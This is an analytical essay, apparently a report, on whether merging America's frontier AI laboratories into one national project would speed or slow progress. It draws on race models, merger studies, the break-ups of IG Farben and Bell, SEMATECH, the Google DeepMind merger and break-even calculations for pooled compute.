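More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government in July to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

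Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Axios also lists obstacles to a slowdown, including the roughly 40 percent of the stock market tied to AI and the fear that China would take the lead.

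The letter's signatures are decent evidence that people inside the laboratories feel pressed by competition. But some of the signatories run those laboratories, and it is convenient for an executive to blame the pace on rivals. The letter does not commit any signatory to slowing down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, but warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

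Agreements between competitors to produce less are suspect under antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists restrictions on output among the concerns that joint safety work could raise. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may keep laboratories from cooperating. If he is right, the laboratories go faster than they would like partly because agreeing to slow down is legally risky. A single merged project could slow down without such an agreement.

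The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed later in September, dealt with a small part of this. Mowshowitz reads it as permission for the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards. But the accord sets no penalties and, as Gan argues, leaves each company with the same incentive to hurry.

In November Amodei asked Congress for legal speed limits on AI development, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competitors. That is the outlet's interpretation, and Amodei has said only that the company may lengthen the period. But it fits the race models' prediction that a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

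OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, according to UA.News. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI also published a record of how well its models predict text before any further training, and suggested using it to track and help pace progress. Such a measure would matter if laboratories ever agreed to slow down together, because each would need to know that the others were complying.

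Amodei has another reason for staying near the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a successful laboratory with good safety practices pressures others to adopt the same practices, because recruits and customers ask for them. He admits that this works better when the laboratory is in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

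In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front makes other laboratories race to superintelligence too. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy still partly works from second place. Their disagreement depends on how much influence a laboratory would lose by falling back a few months, which neither estimates. Both assume that one strong competitor makes the rest go faster.

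### New methods, chips and money

Progress sped up during these years of rivalry, but rivalry is not the only possible explanation. The index has risen fastest since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch estimates that these models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. OpenAI had found a better method, and the other companies soon had versions of it. The number of serious American competitors did not jump in September 2024.

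Chips also became far more plentiful. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Investors have also supplied large sums, including $81.3 billion in Anthropic's November share sale, which UA.News calls the largest in history.

Rivalry probably accounts for some of the investment in AI laboratories, since investors pay for chips partly because they hope their laboratory will beat the others. But a single company selling the same services to the same customers would also have attracted capital, and nobody knows how much. The United States has no merged project to compare with, so even with a perfect record of how the laboratories reacted to each other, we could not work out how fast a merged project would have moved with the same chips, money and customers.

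### China's crowded field

China also has several competing laboratories, but they have far fewer chips. Since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

The four Chinese laboratories in the table were closer together in mid-2026 than the five American ones, with 3.5 points between the highest and lowest, or about three months of progress. Among the models Epoch scores, DeepSeek had the highest Chinese score in December 2025, followed by Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot again and Alibaba again by May 2026. The highest Chinese score rose from 146.6 to 153.2 in that time, a rate of 14 points a year, which is as fast as the American frontier rose.

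Chinese AI developers also compete on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a model for a small fraction of what others charged. Within weeks ByteDance undercut the market, Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 percent and Baidu made two of its models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July that he had not meant to start a price war and was charging slightly more than his costs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight. Many developers there publish their models for anyone to download, which makes high prices even harder to sustain.

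In the inverted-U model, competition this strong should make lagging firms give up, and at least one did. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, said in January 2025 that his company would stop training the largest models and work with Alibaba instead. The leading laboratories kept going, probably because most of them don't depend on revenue from their models to fund research, so a price war discourages them much less. Alibaba has its shopping and cloud businesses, and a hedge fund that Liang co-founded pays for DeepSeek.

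Chinese laboratories have progressed quickly in a crowded field despite scarce chips, but they have been following American ones, so their record is not clear proof that competition produces fast progress. Epoch AI found that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and skip experiments that failed. The article estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. Their pace therefore depends partly on American progress. Domestic rivalry may help them catch up quickly, but they have not yet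 had to advance without an American lead to follow.

Chinese laboratories might also slow down if they had less to copy, which affects how a merged American project would fare against them. ChinaTalk estimates that if American laboratories waited an extra six months to release their models, Chinese ones would lose roughly six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. Limits on American chips or on automated research would shrink the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that the United States would lose it.

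## What happened when competitors merged, pooled research or were broken up

Neither the United States nor China has combined its leading AI laboratories into one organisation. The closest precedents come from other industries, where rivals have merged or shared their research and governments have split large companies into competing ones. In nearly all of these cases, however, outside competitors remained.

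### One owner, two research teams

When two research teams try to develop the same product, each one's success reduces what the other can earn. Rivals ignore the loss they cause each other, but a company that owns both teams bears it. Economists disagree about how the company responds.

*A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) starts with at least three firms, each with one research team. A firm's spending determines the chance w that its team discovers a new product. If only one firm discovers the product, it earns a profit of 1. If two do, each earns a smaller profit δ, and if three or more do, price competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

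Now two of the firms merge. Before the merger, a team that succeeded alongside the other one still earned δ for its owner. Afterwards a second success adds nothing, because the owner already has the product. With n firms at the start, the merger therefore lowers the return on extra effort by

δw(1 − w)^(n−2)

This is the lost δ multiplied by the chance that the other team succeeds and every outsider fails. The merged firm cuts effort in both teams. Outsiders increase theirs because they are now less likely to face a competing discovery.

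As an invented example, suppose there are three firms, δ is 0.25 and a chance w of success costs w²/2. Before any merger, each firm's team has a 44 percent chance of success. If two of the firms merge, each of their teams has a 37 percent chance and the outsider has 55 percent. The chance that somebody makes the discovery stays at about 82 percent. But if the outsider is foreign, the home country's chance of making it falls from 68 to 60 percent.

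In the model, a merger reduces total effort when there are few firms. In one of the paper's examples, the industry must have more than about 30 firms for the extra effort by firms outside the merger to outweigh the merged firms' cuts.

In *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* (2018), Denicolò and Polo reply that Federico and colleagues assume the merged firm treats its two teams alike, when it might do better to close one and expand the other. Their longer paper, *The innovation theory of harm* (2018), gives an example in which an invention is worth €100. Each euro of research adds 1.25 percentage points to a team's chance of success, so €80 guarantees success. If two rivals both succeed, each has an even chance of getting the patent.

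Each rival spends €32 and has a 40 percent chance. At that point one more euro brings in exactly one euro, because a success is worth €100 if the other firm fails and €50 on average if it doesn't. Together they succeed 64 percent of the time. A merged firm spends €80 on one team and always succeeds. (The rivals could also settle into a pattern in which one does all the research and the other none, and then a merger would change nothing.)

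That example is extreme because each extra euro adds the same amount to the chance of success. Denicolò and Polo also solve a case in which doubling the chance of success costs four times as much. The table uses their formulas and gives the value of the invention and all spending as multiples of what one team would have to spend to be certain of success.

| Value of the invention | Total spending, two rivals | Chance of success, two rivals | Total spending, merged | Chance of success, merged |
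|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 64% | 0.22 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 89% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.47 | 98% | 1.00 | 100% |

The merger reduces both spending and the chance of success for the least valuable invention. For the most valuable one, spending falls by a third and success becomes certain, because the rivals had both been paying for the same discovery. A study of research budgets alone would show a decline in both cases.

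AI doesn't fit the bottom row, even though the prize is enormous, because the merged firm's advantage there depends on spending enough to guarantee success, and no amount of money can do that in AI research. The model also covers only whether a discovery happens, not when. And it leaves no competitor outside the merged firm, whereas the model of Federico and colleagues always has at least one.

Both sides had an interest in the argument. The three economists who developed the first model all worked for the European Commission in 2017, when it used the theory in its decision on the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. Valletti was its chief competition economist. The economic consultancy Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie sponsored Denicolò and Polo's research.

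*Mergers and R&D Investment* (Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2026) uses a more general model, in which firms can earn something even when their research fails, as an AI laboratory does when it keeps selling its current system. In this model, a merger can raise or lower research, depending on how steeply costs rise and how much innovation there was before the merger. A merger is more likely to increase research if each division's research makes the other's more productive. But if one division can adopt the other's finished innovation, each may leave the work to the other. A merged AI project would have both kinds of sharing, so theory alone can't settle how much research it would do.

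### Drug companies after a merger

In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) studied pharmaceutical mergers in Europe. They used the European Commission's merger reports to identify which markets each merger affected and who the other competitors were. They matched the merged companies and their rivals with similar companies unaffected by any merger, then compared how patenting changed in each group.

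*Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) reports that within four years patenting fell by more than 40 percent at the merged companies and by 25 percent at their rivals. Research spending fell too.

The decline came mainly in fields where both merging companies had already held patents. Duplication is most likely there, so some of the lost research may have repeated something the company could already do, although a second attempt can turn out better than the first. When Novartis bought the cancer business of GlaxoSmithKline, the Commission feared that Novartis would drop two promising drugs for skin and ovarian cancer because it would then own others that worked in the same way. The Commission approved the deal only on condition that Novartis sell the two drugs.

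Avoiding duplication can't easily explain why the rivals cut back, since they had no way to divide up the work with the merged company. Their decline also contradicts Federico and colleagues' prediction that outsiders do more. In the model Haucap and colleagues use, a merger in a research-intensive industry leaves less business to win from competitors, so every company has less reason to innovate. Haucap and Stiebale concluded that these mergers reduce innovation in the whole market, Fierce Pharma reports. A less worrying explanation is that companies merge when a field is running out of ideas and patenting would have dropped anyway. Matching similar companies reduces that problem but can't eliminate it.

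Carmine Ornaghi's earlier study of drug company mergers found that patenting fell by more than 25 percent but research spending by only about 6 percent. This would mean slower progress if the merged companies got less from their research, but not if they only patented a smaller share of what they found.

Outside pharmaceuticals, the results vary more. Haucap and Stiebale describe a study by Morzenti that uses a 2000 change in American law, which exempted many smaller mergers from reporting. The exempt mergers reduced patenting by about 30 percent. Two other studies found that mergers increased innovation, but at least one could not separate mergers between competitors from other kinds, such as those between a manufacturer and its supplier. When the number of hard-disk makers fell from five to three, research spending, patents and new products increased at some of the companies, and results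 at the others were mixed.

In a review for the European Commission, Haucap and Stiebale conclude that mergers between competitors reduce innovation on average, especially in concentrated industries that do a lot of research. That seems a fair reading of the studies they describe. AI is also a concentrated industry that does a lot of research, but competitors remained after these mergers, so the studies measure only a partial loss of rivalry.

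Competition can also affect which projects companies choose. According to the review, Kevin Bryan and colleagues found that competition in drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic pushed companies towards less promising projects that they could finish quickly. If AI laboratories behave the same way, rivalry could bring forward a modest capability and delay a more difficult one.

### The break-up of IG Farben

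In 1925 the largest German chemical companies merged to form IG Farben, which became the largest chemical company in the world. It accounted for 5.8 percent of all patents by German inventors and up to 16.5 percent of those in chemistry. After the Second World War the Allies broke it up because of its crimes, which included using slave labour at Auschwitz, and its importance to the German war economy. By 1952 they had split it into three large companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and about a dozen smaller ones.

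To economists, the Allied breakup of IG Farben is close to a merger in reverse. Companies usually choose when to merge, often because of how their research is going, but the Allies had other reasons for breaking up the company and divided it largely along the borders of their occupation zones.

*Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (Poege, 2022) studies how the break-up affected patenting in 135 fields of chemical technology from 1925 to 1961. Poege explains in ProMarket that he built the dataset from more than 1.2 million German patents. For each field, he calculated how much the break-up would have reduced concentration before the war, using an index that adds up the squares of all companies' shares of patents. If IG Farben held 60 percent of a field and its three main successors would have held 20 percent each, the index falls by 0.24, from 0.36 to 0.12 (ignoring other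 companies). If all of IG Farben's patents in the field came from laboratories that went to a single successor, the index doesn't change.

Before the break-up, patenting followed similar trends in the fields that the break-up would strongly affect and those it would barely affect. Afterwards, patenting grew much faster in the strongly affected fields. Judging by how closely later patents resembled them, the average quality of patents dipped at first but recovered within a few years. Foreign patenting in Germany also rose after the war, but that increase came before the break-up was complete.

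Most of the growth came from German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben. Its successors also patented more, and each concentrated on a narrower range of work. Poege argues that the successors did more research and other companies learned from it. Companies that worked on technology similar to IG Farben's responded more strongly than those that only sold similar products, which supports this explanation. Ederer (2021) adds in *Discussion of “Competition and Innovation”* that new suppliers entered the market and prices fell.

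Competing companies did less research after the drug mergers and more after this break-up. Both studies therefore suggest that merging some AI laboratories could also slow the ones left outside. But a single national project would leave no domestic companies outside to respond, so reversing the German result would not give a good estimate of the project's effect.

The break-up also gave each of IG Farben's successors free licences to all of the old company's patents. They therefore began competing with a shared stock of knowledge, an advantage that separate AI laboratories don't have. This is more like a government dissolving a national project than like laboratories that have always been separate.

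A merger does not necessarily remove duplication. IG Farben, which was formed by a merger, kept at least 25 research laboratories, and almost all of its main factories still made a broad range of the same chemicals. Three of its scientists won Nobel prizes, so a dominant company that keeps many laboratories can produce important discoveries, although IG Farben also faced competitors at home and abroad.

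### Bell and its suppliers

The American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, also had a celebrated laboratory. In 1984 its owner, AT&T, settled an antitrust case by giving up the regional telephone companies, but kept Bell Labs and the factories that made its equipment. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer (2022) compared patenting in telecommunications with patenting in other fields. They found that American patenting related to telecommunications rose by 19 percent, and that companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the growth.

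The regional companies had mostly been customers for Bell's equipment, and after the break-up they could buy more freely from other manufacturers. The government had not divided one research team into several competing teams, and Bell had outside competitors, including foreign ones, both before and after the break-up. The case therefore provides little evidence about pooling laboratories, but it suggests that a dominant organisation can slow progress by keeping others out of the market. A national AI project would do the same if the government stopped anyone else from training advanced models or gave the project first claim on every new chip.

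### Shared research between companies that still compete

Companies can combine some of their research without merging. In 1987, worried about competition from Japan, 14 American semiconductor companies formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year. The members kept designing and selling competing chips, and Japanese companies and other American chipmakers remained outside the consortium.

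Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested two ideas about the purpose of SEMATECH. If companies had been neglecting research that also helps their competitors, the consortium might commit them to doing more of it, and their spending should rise. If they had been duplicating each other's work, sharing it should let them spend less. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor companies before and after 1987, and found that membership reduced research spending by about $300 million a year in total, three times the federal contribution.

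They took the drop in spending as evidence that members were sharing research and got more from each dollar because they no longer had to repeat each other's experiments. But members could also have cut useful research, and we can't tell which happened from spending figures alone. We would need to know whether better chips arrived sooner or later than they otherwise would have.

There is some evidence that pooling research did not slow chipmakers down. New generations of chip manufacturing technology came about every three years in the 1980s and about every two in the later 1990s. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, gives some of the credit to SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, and to the shared technology roadmaps that showed suppliers which machines the industry would need and when. The evidence is only suggestive,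 because demand for computers was also growing quickly and chipmakers were still racing each other to use the new machines.

SEMATECH resembles the halfway arrangement that Hadshar and Davidson mention, in which one organisation does the pre-training and several companies build competing products from the resulting model. The main difference is that SEMATECH's members kept their own research departments, so unlike laboratories that gave up pre-training, they could continue without the consortium if it chose badly.

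Cartels are almost the opposite, since their members stop competing on price but keep their research separate. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study by Hyo Kang of every cartel that American authorities prosecuted, which found more innovation while the cartels operated than after the authorities shut them down. Kang's explanation is that companies that find it hard to borrow can pay for more research when their prices are high. AI laboratories that depend on investors might benefit from softer price competition in the same way. That would be an argument for letting them earn more, which would not require putting them under one owner.

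### Rivals at home and competitors abroad

A merged national project would still face foreign competitors. Two studies look at domestic rivalry in industries that already had foreign competition.

In *Competing at Home to Win Abroad* (2001), Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter studied which Japanese industries won the largest shares of world exports. They measured domestic rivalry by how much companies' market shares changed from year to year, reasoning that shares stay stable when companies avoid competing with each other. Industries with more rivalry at home exported more successfully, especially where companies spent heavily on research. Industries protected from imports tended to export less successfully.

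This contradicts the idea that a country needs a single champion to compete abroad. But unstable market shares may result from rapid innovation as well as cause it, since a company with a new product takes customers from the others. Export share also measures a country's position relative to other countries, and an industry can raise it by making cheaper or more reliable products without reaching any new capability sooner.

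In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion, Jing Cai and colleagues studied subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs in China, using records of all medium-sized and large industrial companies from 1998 to 2007. Productivity grew faster when this support went to competitive industries, or when the government spread it widely within an industry instead of concentrating it on a few companies. Support for younger and more productive companies also helped. Companies still faced both domestic and foreign competitors.

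A government could therefore speed up an industry without choosing one winner, at least when the industry is catching up. The study relies on productivity figures, however, and Griffith and Van Reenen note that for most companies growth in such figures reflects the adoption of existing technology rather than the invention of something new. Chinese manufacturers in those years had plenty of foreign technology to adopt. Their factories could also be far smaller than an AI data centre, so they lost less of the advantage of scale when money was spread across many companies than AI laboratories would.

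### Google Brain and DeepMind

Two large AI laboratories have merged, but they already had the same owner. Google started its Brain team in 2011 and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Brain researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On 20 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google combined the two laboratories as Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

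Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that putting the talent in one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The two laboratories had been duplicating expensive work. Google's researchers had trained the large language model PaLM, while DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla. The merger put their researchers under one leadership and concentrated their effort on one family of models, Gemini. *The Information* had reported in March that the two groups were already working on Gemini together, so some of the pooling began before the merger.

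Google released the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the announcement. That is fast for a new family of large models, but Google did not lead Epoch AI's index until March 2025, 23 months after the merger. In the meantime it kept consolidating, moving more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024 and adding the team behind the Gemini app that October.

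Google might have taken longer with two laboratories, or one of them might have found a better method by itself, but there is no comparable case to show which. Google's spending on chips and data centres also rose steeply in these years, and ChatGPT had given it an urgent reason to move staff and computing power into language models whether or not it merged the laboratories.

Even if we knew that the merger had saved Google a year, the result would apply only partly to a national project. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already owned both laboratories, so joining them did not reduce what it stood to gain from a better model. Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, which a national project would absorb. The merger could therefore show whether pooling staff and chips under one manager helps or causes delay while everyone reorganises, but not how the same people would have behaved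 with no other American laboratory to beat.

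## Pooled computing power against several separate attempts

When Google merged its two laboratories, it pooled their chips and still faced the same outside competitors. A national merger would pool far more chips, but with no domestic rival to beat, the new project might use a smaller share of them for research. How far that share can fall before the merger slows the country down depends mainly on how much the separate laboratories already learn from each other.

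### The break-even share

Suppose N equal laboratories each have computing power K and put a share x of it into research. Each does xK of research itself, and so does each of the other N − 1. If a laboratory can use a fraction s of what each of the others finds, it advances as though it were doing this much research alone:

xK + (N − 1)s·xK = xK[1 + (N − 1)s]

A merged project has computing power NK. If its research share is m, it does mNK of research and can use all of the findings. It is therefore faster than the separate laboratories if

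m/x > [1 + (N − 1)s] / N

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the fraction of the rivals' research share that a merged project has to keep.

| Spillover s | Two laboratories | Three laboratories | Five laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If there are three laboratories and none of their findings reach one another, the project's research share can fall to a third of what the rivals chose before the project becomes slower than they were. If half of each laboratory's findings reach the others, the share can fall only to two thirds of the rivals' level. If all findings reach every laboratory, pooling adds nothing, and any fall in the research share makes the project slower than the rivals were.

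A finding counts towards s only if the laboratory would not have made it anyway. Three laboratories that secretly run the same experiment learn nothing from each other, whereas a merged project could run it once and use the remaining chips for something else.

Real laboratories have unequal numbers of chips, which reduces the advantage of merging. If the leader has half of the country's chips and there are no spillovers, a merger only doubles what the fastest laboratory has. The project then has to keep half of the leader's research share, however many smaller laboratories join.

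### The same comparison in months

Gan does not model a merger that pools chips, but we can apply his timing formula to one. The resulting months are our own arithmetic, not his results, and they assume no spillovers. In his main scenario, three laboratories with a research share of 50 percent finish the takeoff period in 18 months. A merged project with three times one laboratory's chips and a research share of m would finish in T months, where

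2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/3m) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At m = 0.5, the square root is 0.577 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 2.056 and T is about 12.5 months. The project saves about 5.5 months if it works as hard as its predecessors did. At a research share of 16.7 percent, it takes 18 months and saves no time, and at 10 percent it takes 21 months.

The square root comes from Gan's assumption that the elasticity of research, which measures how much faster research goes with more computing power, is 0.5. A laboratory therefore needs four times the computing power to double its pace. The next table shows the months for other elasticities, keeping the separate laboratories at 18 months.

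| Merged project's research share | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.7 months | 9.8 months | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 14.5 months | 12.5 months | 10.4 months |
| 16.7% | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 10% | 19.9 months | 21.0 months | 22.0 months |

A higher elasticity increases both the speed gained from a larger research effort and the speed lost from a smaller one. It doesn't change the break-even share of 16.7 percent, because at that share the merged project puts as many chips into research as each rival did, and equal efforts move at the same pace at any elasticity.

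With spillovers, the break-even share is independent of the elasticity only if we add up everyone's research before allowing for diminishing returns. If we allowed for diminishing returns before adding, three laboratories that shared everything would outpace a merged project doing the same amount of research. That makes little sense, since the project could organise itself as three teams that share everything.

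Gan assumes that each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so it would triple in nine and a half months without a merger. A merged project with an unchanged research share can therefore save at most that much time, however long the takeoff period lasts.

Pooling chips would let the project go faster, but that hardly matters if its managers have already chosen a finishing date. In Gan's model, a cautious sole owner with one laboratory's chips takes 69 months. With three times as many chips, that owner would cut the research share to a third of its previous level and still take 69 months, because extra chips don't speed up safety research in the model. An owner who ignored the danger would finish in under ten months.

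### Whether separate efforts add up

The race models were much less favourable to a merger. In Loury's model, the independent teams' chances of success add up, so the country benefits from every team's work even if the teams never share anything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise look at the total speed of all firms. When efforts add up, dividing the chips does not slow progress, and the break-even point is close to 100 percent even without spillovers.

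The break-even formula with s = 0 makes the opposite assumption. Each laboratory accumulates its own progress, and the country is only as far along as its most advanced laboratory. This fits if the next capability mainly needs scale, because three models that each have a third of the necessary training don't make one finished model. If the capability needs an idea that nobody has had yet, three independent searches may be as good as one search three times the size, provided they look in different places.

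Scale seems to have mattered more so far. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models.

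This favours pooling, but less than it appears to. The study counts the computing power used to train each finished model, but not the experiments the developer ran to decide what to train. It also excludes reasoning models, the most important new method of the period. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. They also expect better methods to matter more if growth in computing power slows.

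### The value of trying several approaches

If nobody knows which method will work, trying several at once can produce a working one sooner, even if most of them fail. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for the US Air Force, the RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, the best alternative is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

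Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40 percent chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another 50 months and $100 million.

With one prototype, the expected time in months is

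20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58

With two prototypes, both designs are poor only 36 percent of the time, so the expected time is

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8

The second prototype even lowers the expected cost, from $90 million to $88 million, because the Air Force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. A third cuts the time to 46.5 months but raises the cost to about $91 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of testing designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is a good objection for a buyer who wants to save money, but it doesn't weaken the case for parallel work when the aim is speed.

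This is hard to apply to AI because the Air Force could buy a second prototype without slowing down the first, whereas a country with a fixed number of chips would slow one project by starting another. It therefore has to weigh the variety of separate attempts against the months that pooling saves.

Suppose every approach has an even chance of being a dead end, and a dead end adds D months. Based on the earlier times for a 50 percent research share, a merged project that backs a single approach takes 12.5 + 0.5D months on average. Three laboratories with three different approaches take 18 + 0.125D, because all three fail only one time in eight. The separate laboratories are faster if a dead end adds more than about 15 months.

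If the three laboratories are trying only two different approaches, keeping them separate is faster only if a dead end causes a delay of more than 22 months. If all three are trying the same approach, the merged project is always faster. The number of laboratories is therefore little help in judging the value of keeping them separate unless we also know how different their methods are.

### Whether competition widens the range of projects

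*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models how firms choose which approaches to an invention to try. Only one of many approaches will work, and all are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to pursue. Firms prefer cheap approaches, but so do their rivals, and an invention that several firms have earns each of them less. Some firms therefore pursue expensive approaches that the others leave alone.

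In an invented example, ten approaches cost from 1 to 10. With the old product, three rivals earn 5 each and a sole owner would earn 35. With the new product, a firm earns 100 if it alone has it, 35 if two firms have it and 15 if three do.

A rival that pursues an approach alone gains 95 if it works, which happens one time in ten, so it will pay up to 9.5. Together, the rivals try nine of the ten approaches, and two or more firms pursue the three cheapest. A sole owner would gain only 65, because it gives up the 35 it already earns, so it pays up to 6.5 and tries six approaches. The rivals succeed 90 percent of the time and spend 52 in total, while the owner succeeds 60 percent of the time and spends 21.

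In Letina's model, a merger never increases variety or duplication and may reduce both. If the number of firms stays the same but competition increases, variety rises and duplication falls, so total spending on research can rise or fall.

The result may not hold if the merger makes research more efficient, as people hope pooling chips would. Letina's firms also have unlimited budgets in the main model and learn nothing from each other. AI laboratories are short of chips and copy each other, so the model is better evidence that competition encourages variety than of how much it does so.

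*Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, by Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, reaches a different answer by modeling firms that divide their investment between projects of different profitability. In this model, a merger can move money from the most profitable project to the alternative. If AI laboratories are all crowding into the same lucrative product, a single owner might spread research more widely.

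### How alike the laboratories are

Rivals can easily end up doing the same work without copying each other. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that much of the knowledge needed for the next advance is public, and the possible ways of attacking a problem often are too. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their laboratories are likely to think of many of the same experiments.

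Some of that repetition is useful, because a second team may succeed where the first failed. But *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that competing firms may repeat each other's work more than the higher chance of success justifies.

The coefficients in Mertens and colleagues' study of 809 models imply that Google gets about 6 times as much out of its training compute as small developers do, Anthropic 9 times, OpenAI 10 times and xAI 13 times. That puts these four leading laboratories within about a factor of two of each other. The estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are very imprecise, and laboratories could be equally efficient for different reasons, so this is only weak evidence that they use the same methods.

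The differences within companies are much larger. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after accounting for release date. Part of that gap comes from specialised models that were not designed to do well on a general test. Even so, the gap suggests that a single organisation can produce models that differ widely in efficiency.

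### How fast findings spread

Laboratories used to publish their most important methods, but the leading American ones now share less in their papers. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and every leading laboratory built on it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

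Staff still move between rival laboratories. Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao worked on ChatGPT there before he became Meta's chief scientist. California, where most of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Even without taking any documents, a researcher who changes jobs knows which experiments failed, information that papers rarely report.

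Open models spread findings too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its own training method, and everyone else could use both. A four-month delay matters little over a decade, but it is more than a fifth of an 18-month takeoff period. So s is smaller when progress is fast, even if findings take just as long to spread.

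These examples show that s is above zero, but not how large it is. Mertens and colleagues come closest to estimating it. They break down by source the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. On a scale where a rise in the test score from 50 to 73 percent counts as 1, progress shared across the field added 0.7 and company-specific methods added 0.3.

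If we take this to mean that 70 percent of findings spread, a merged project would have to keep 80 percent of the rivals' research share. If the 18 months already include the benefit of those spillovers, a project with an unchanged share would take 16.8 months, saving 1.2 months instead of 5.5.

But the 0.7 includes methods that came from universities or that several laboratories discovered independently, and neither kind is a spillover between laboratories. The 0.3 is the average difference in efficiency between OpenAI and Meta, which made the two models, so it doesn't measure what OpenAI discovered in those years. The true s could be well below 0.7.

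How soon the country reaches a given level of AI depends on its fastest laboratory, which has less to copy than those behind it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would fall about seven months further back if they could not follow American ones. That estimate covers only what followers gain, while the break-even calculation depends on how much the leader learns from them.

### Several teams under one management

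One organisation can also try several approaches, and Nelson addressed his advice to a single buyer, the Air Force. In the most famous case, the Manhattan Project, the American authorities began with five methods of producing material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production, according to Scherer. They also continued work on two bomb designs until the end of the war.

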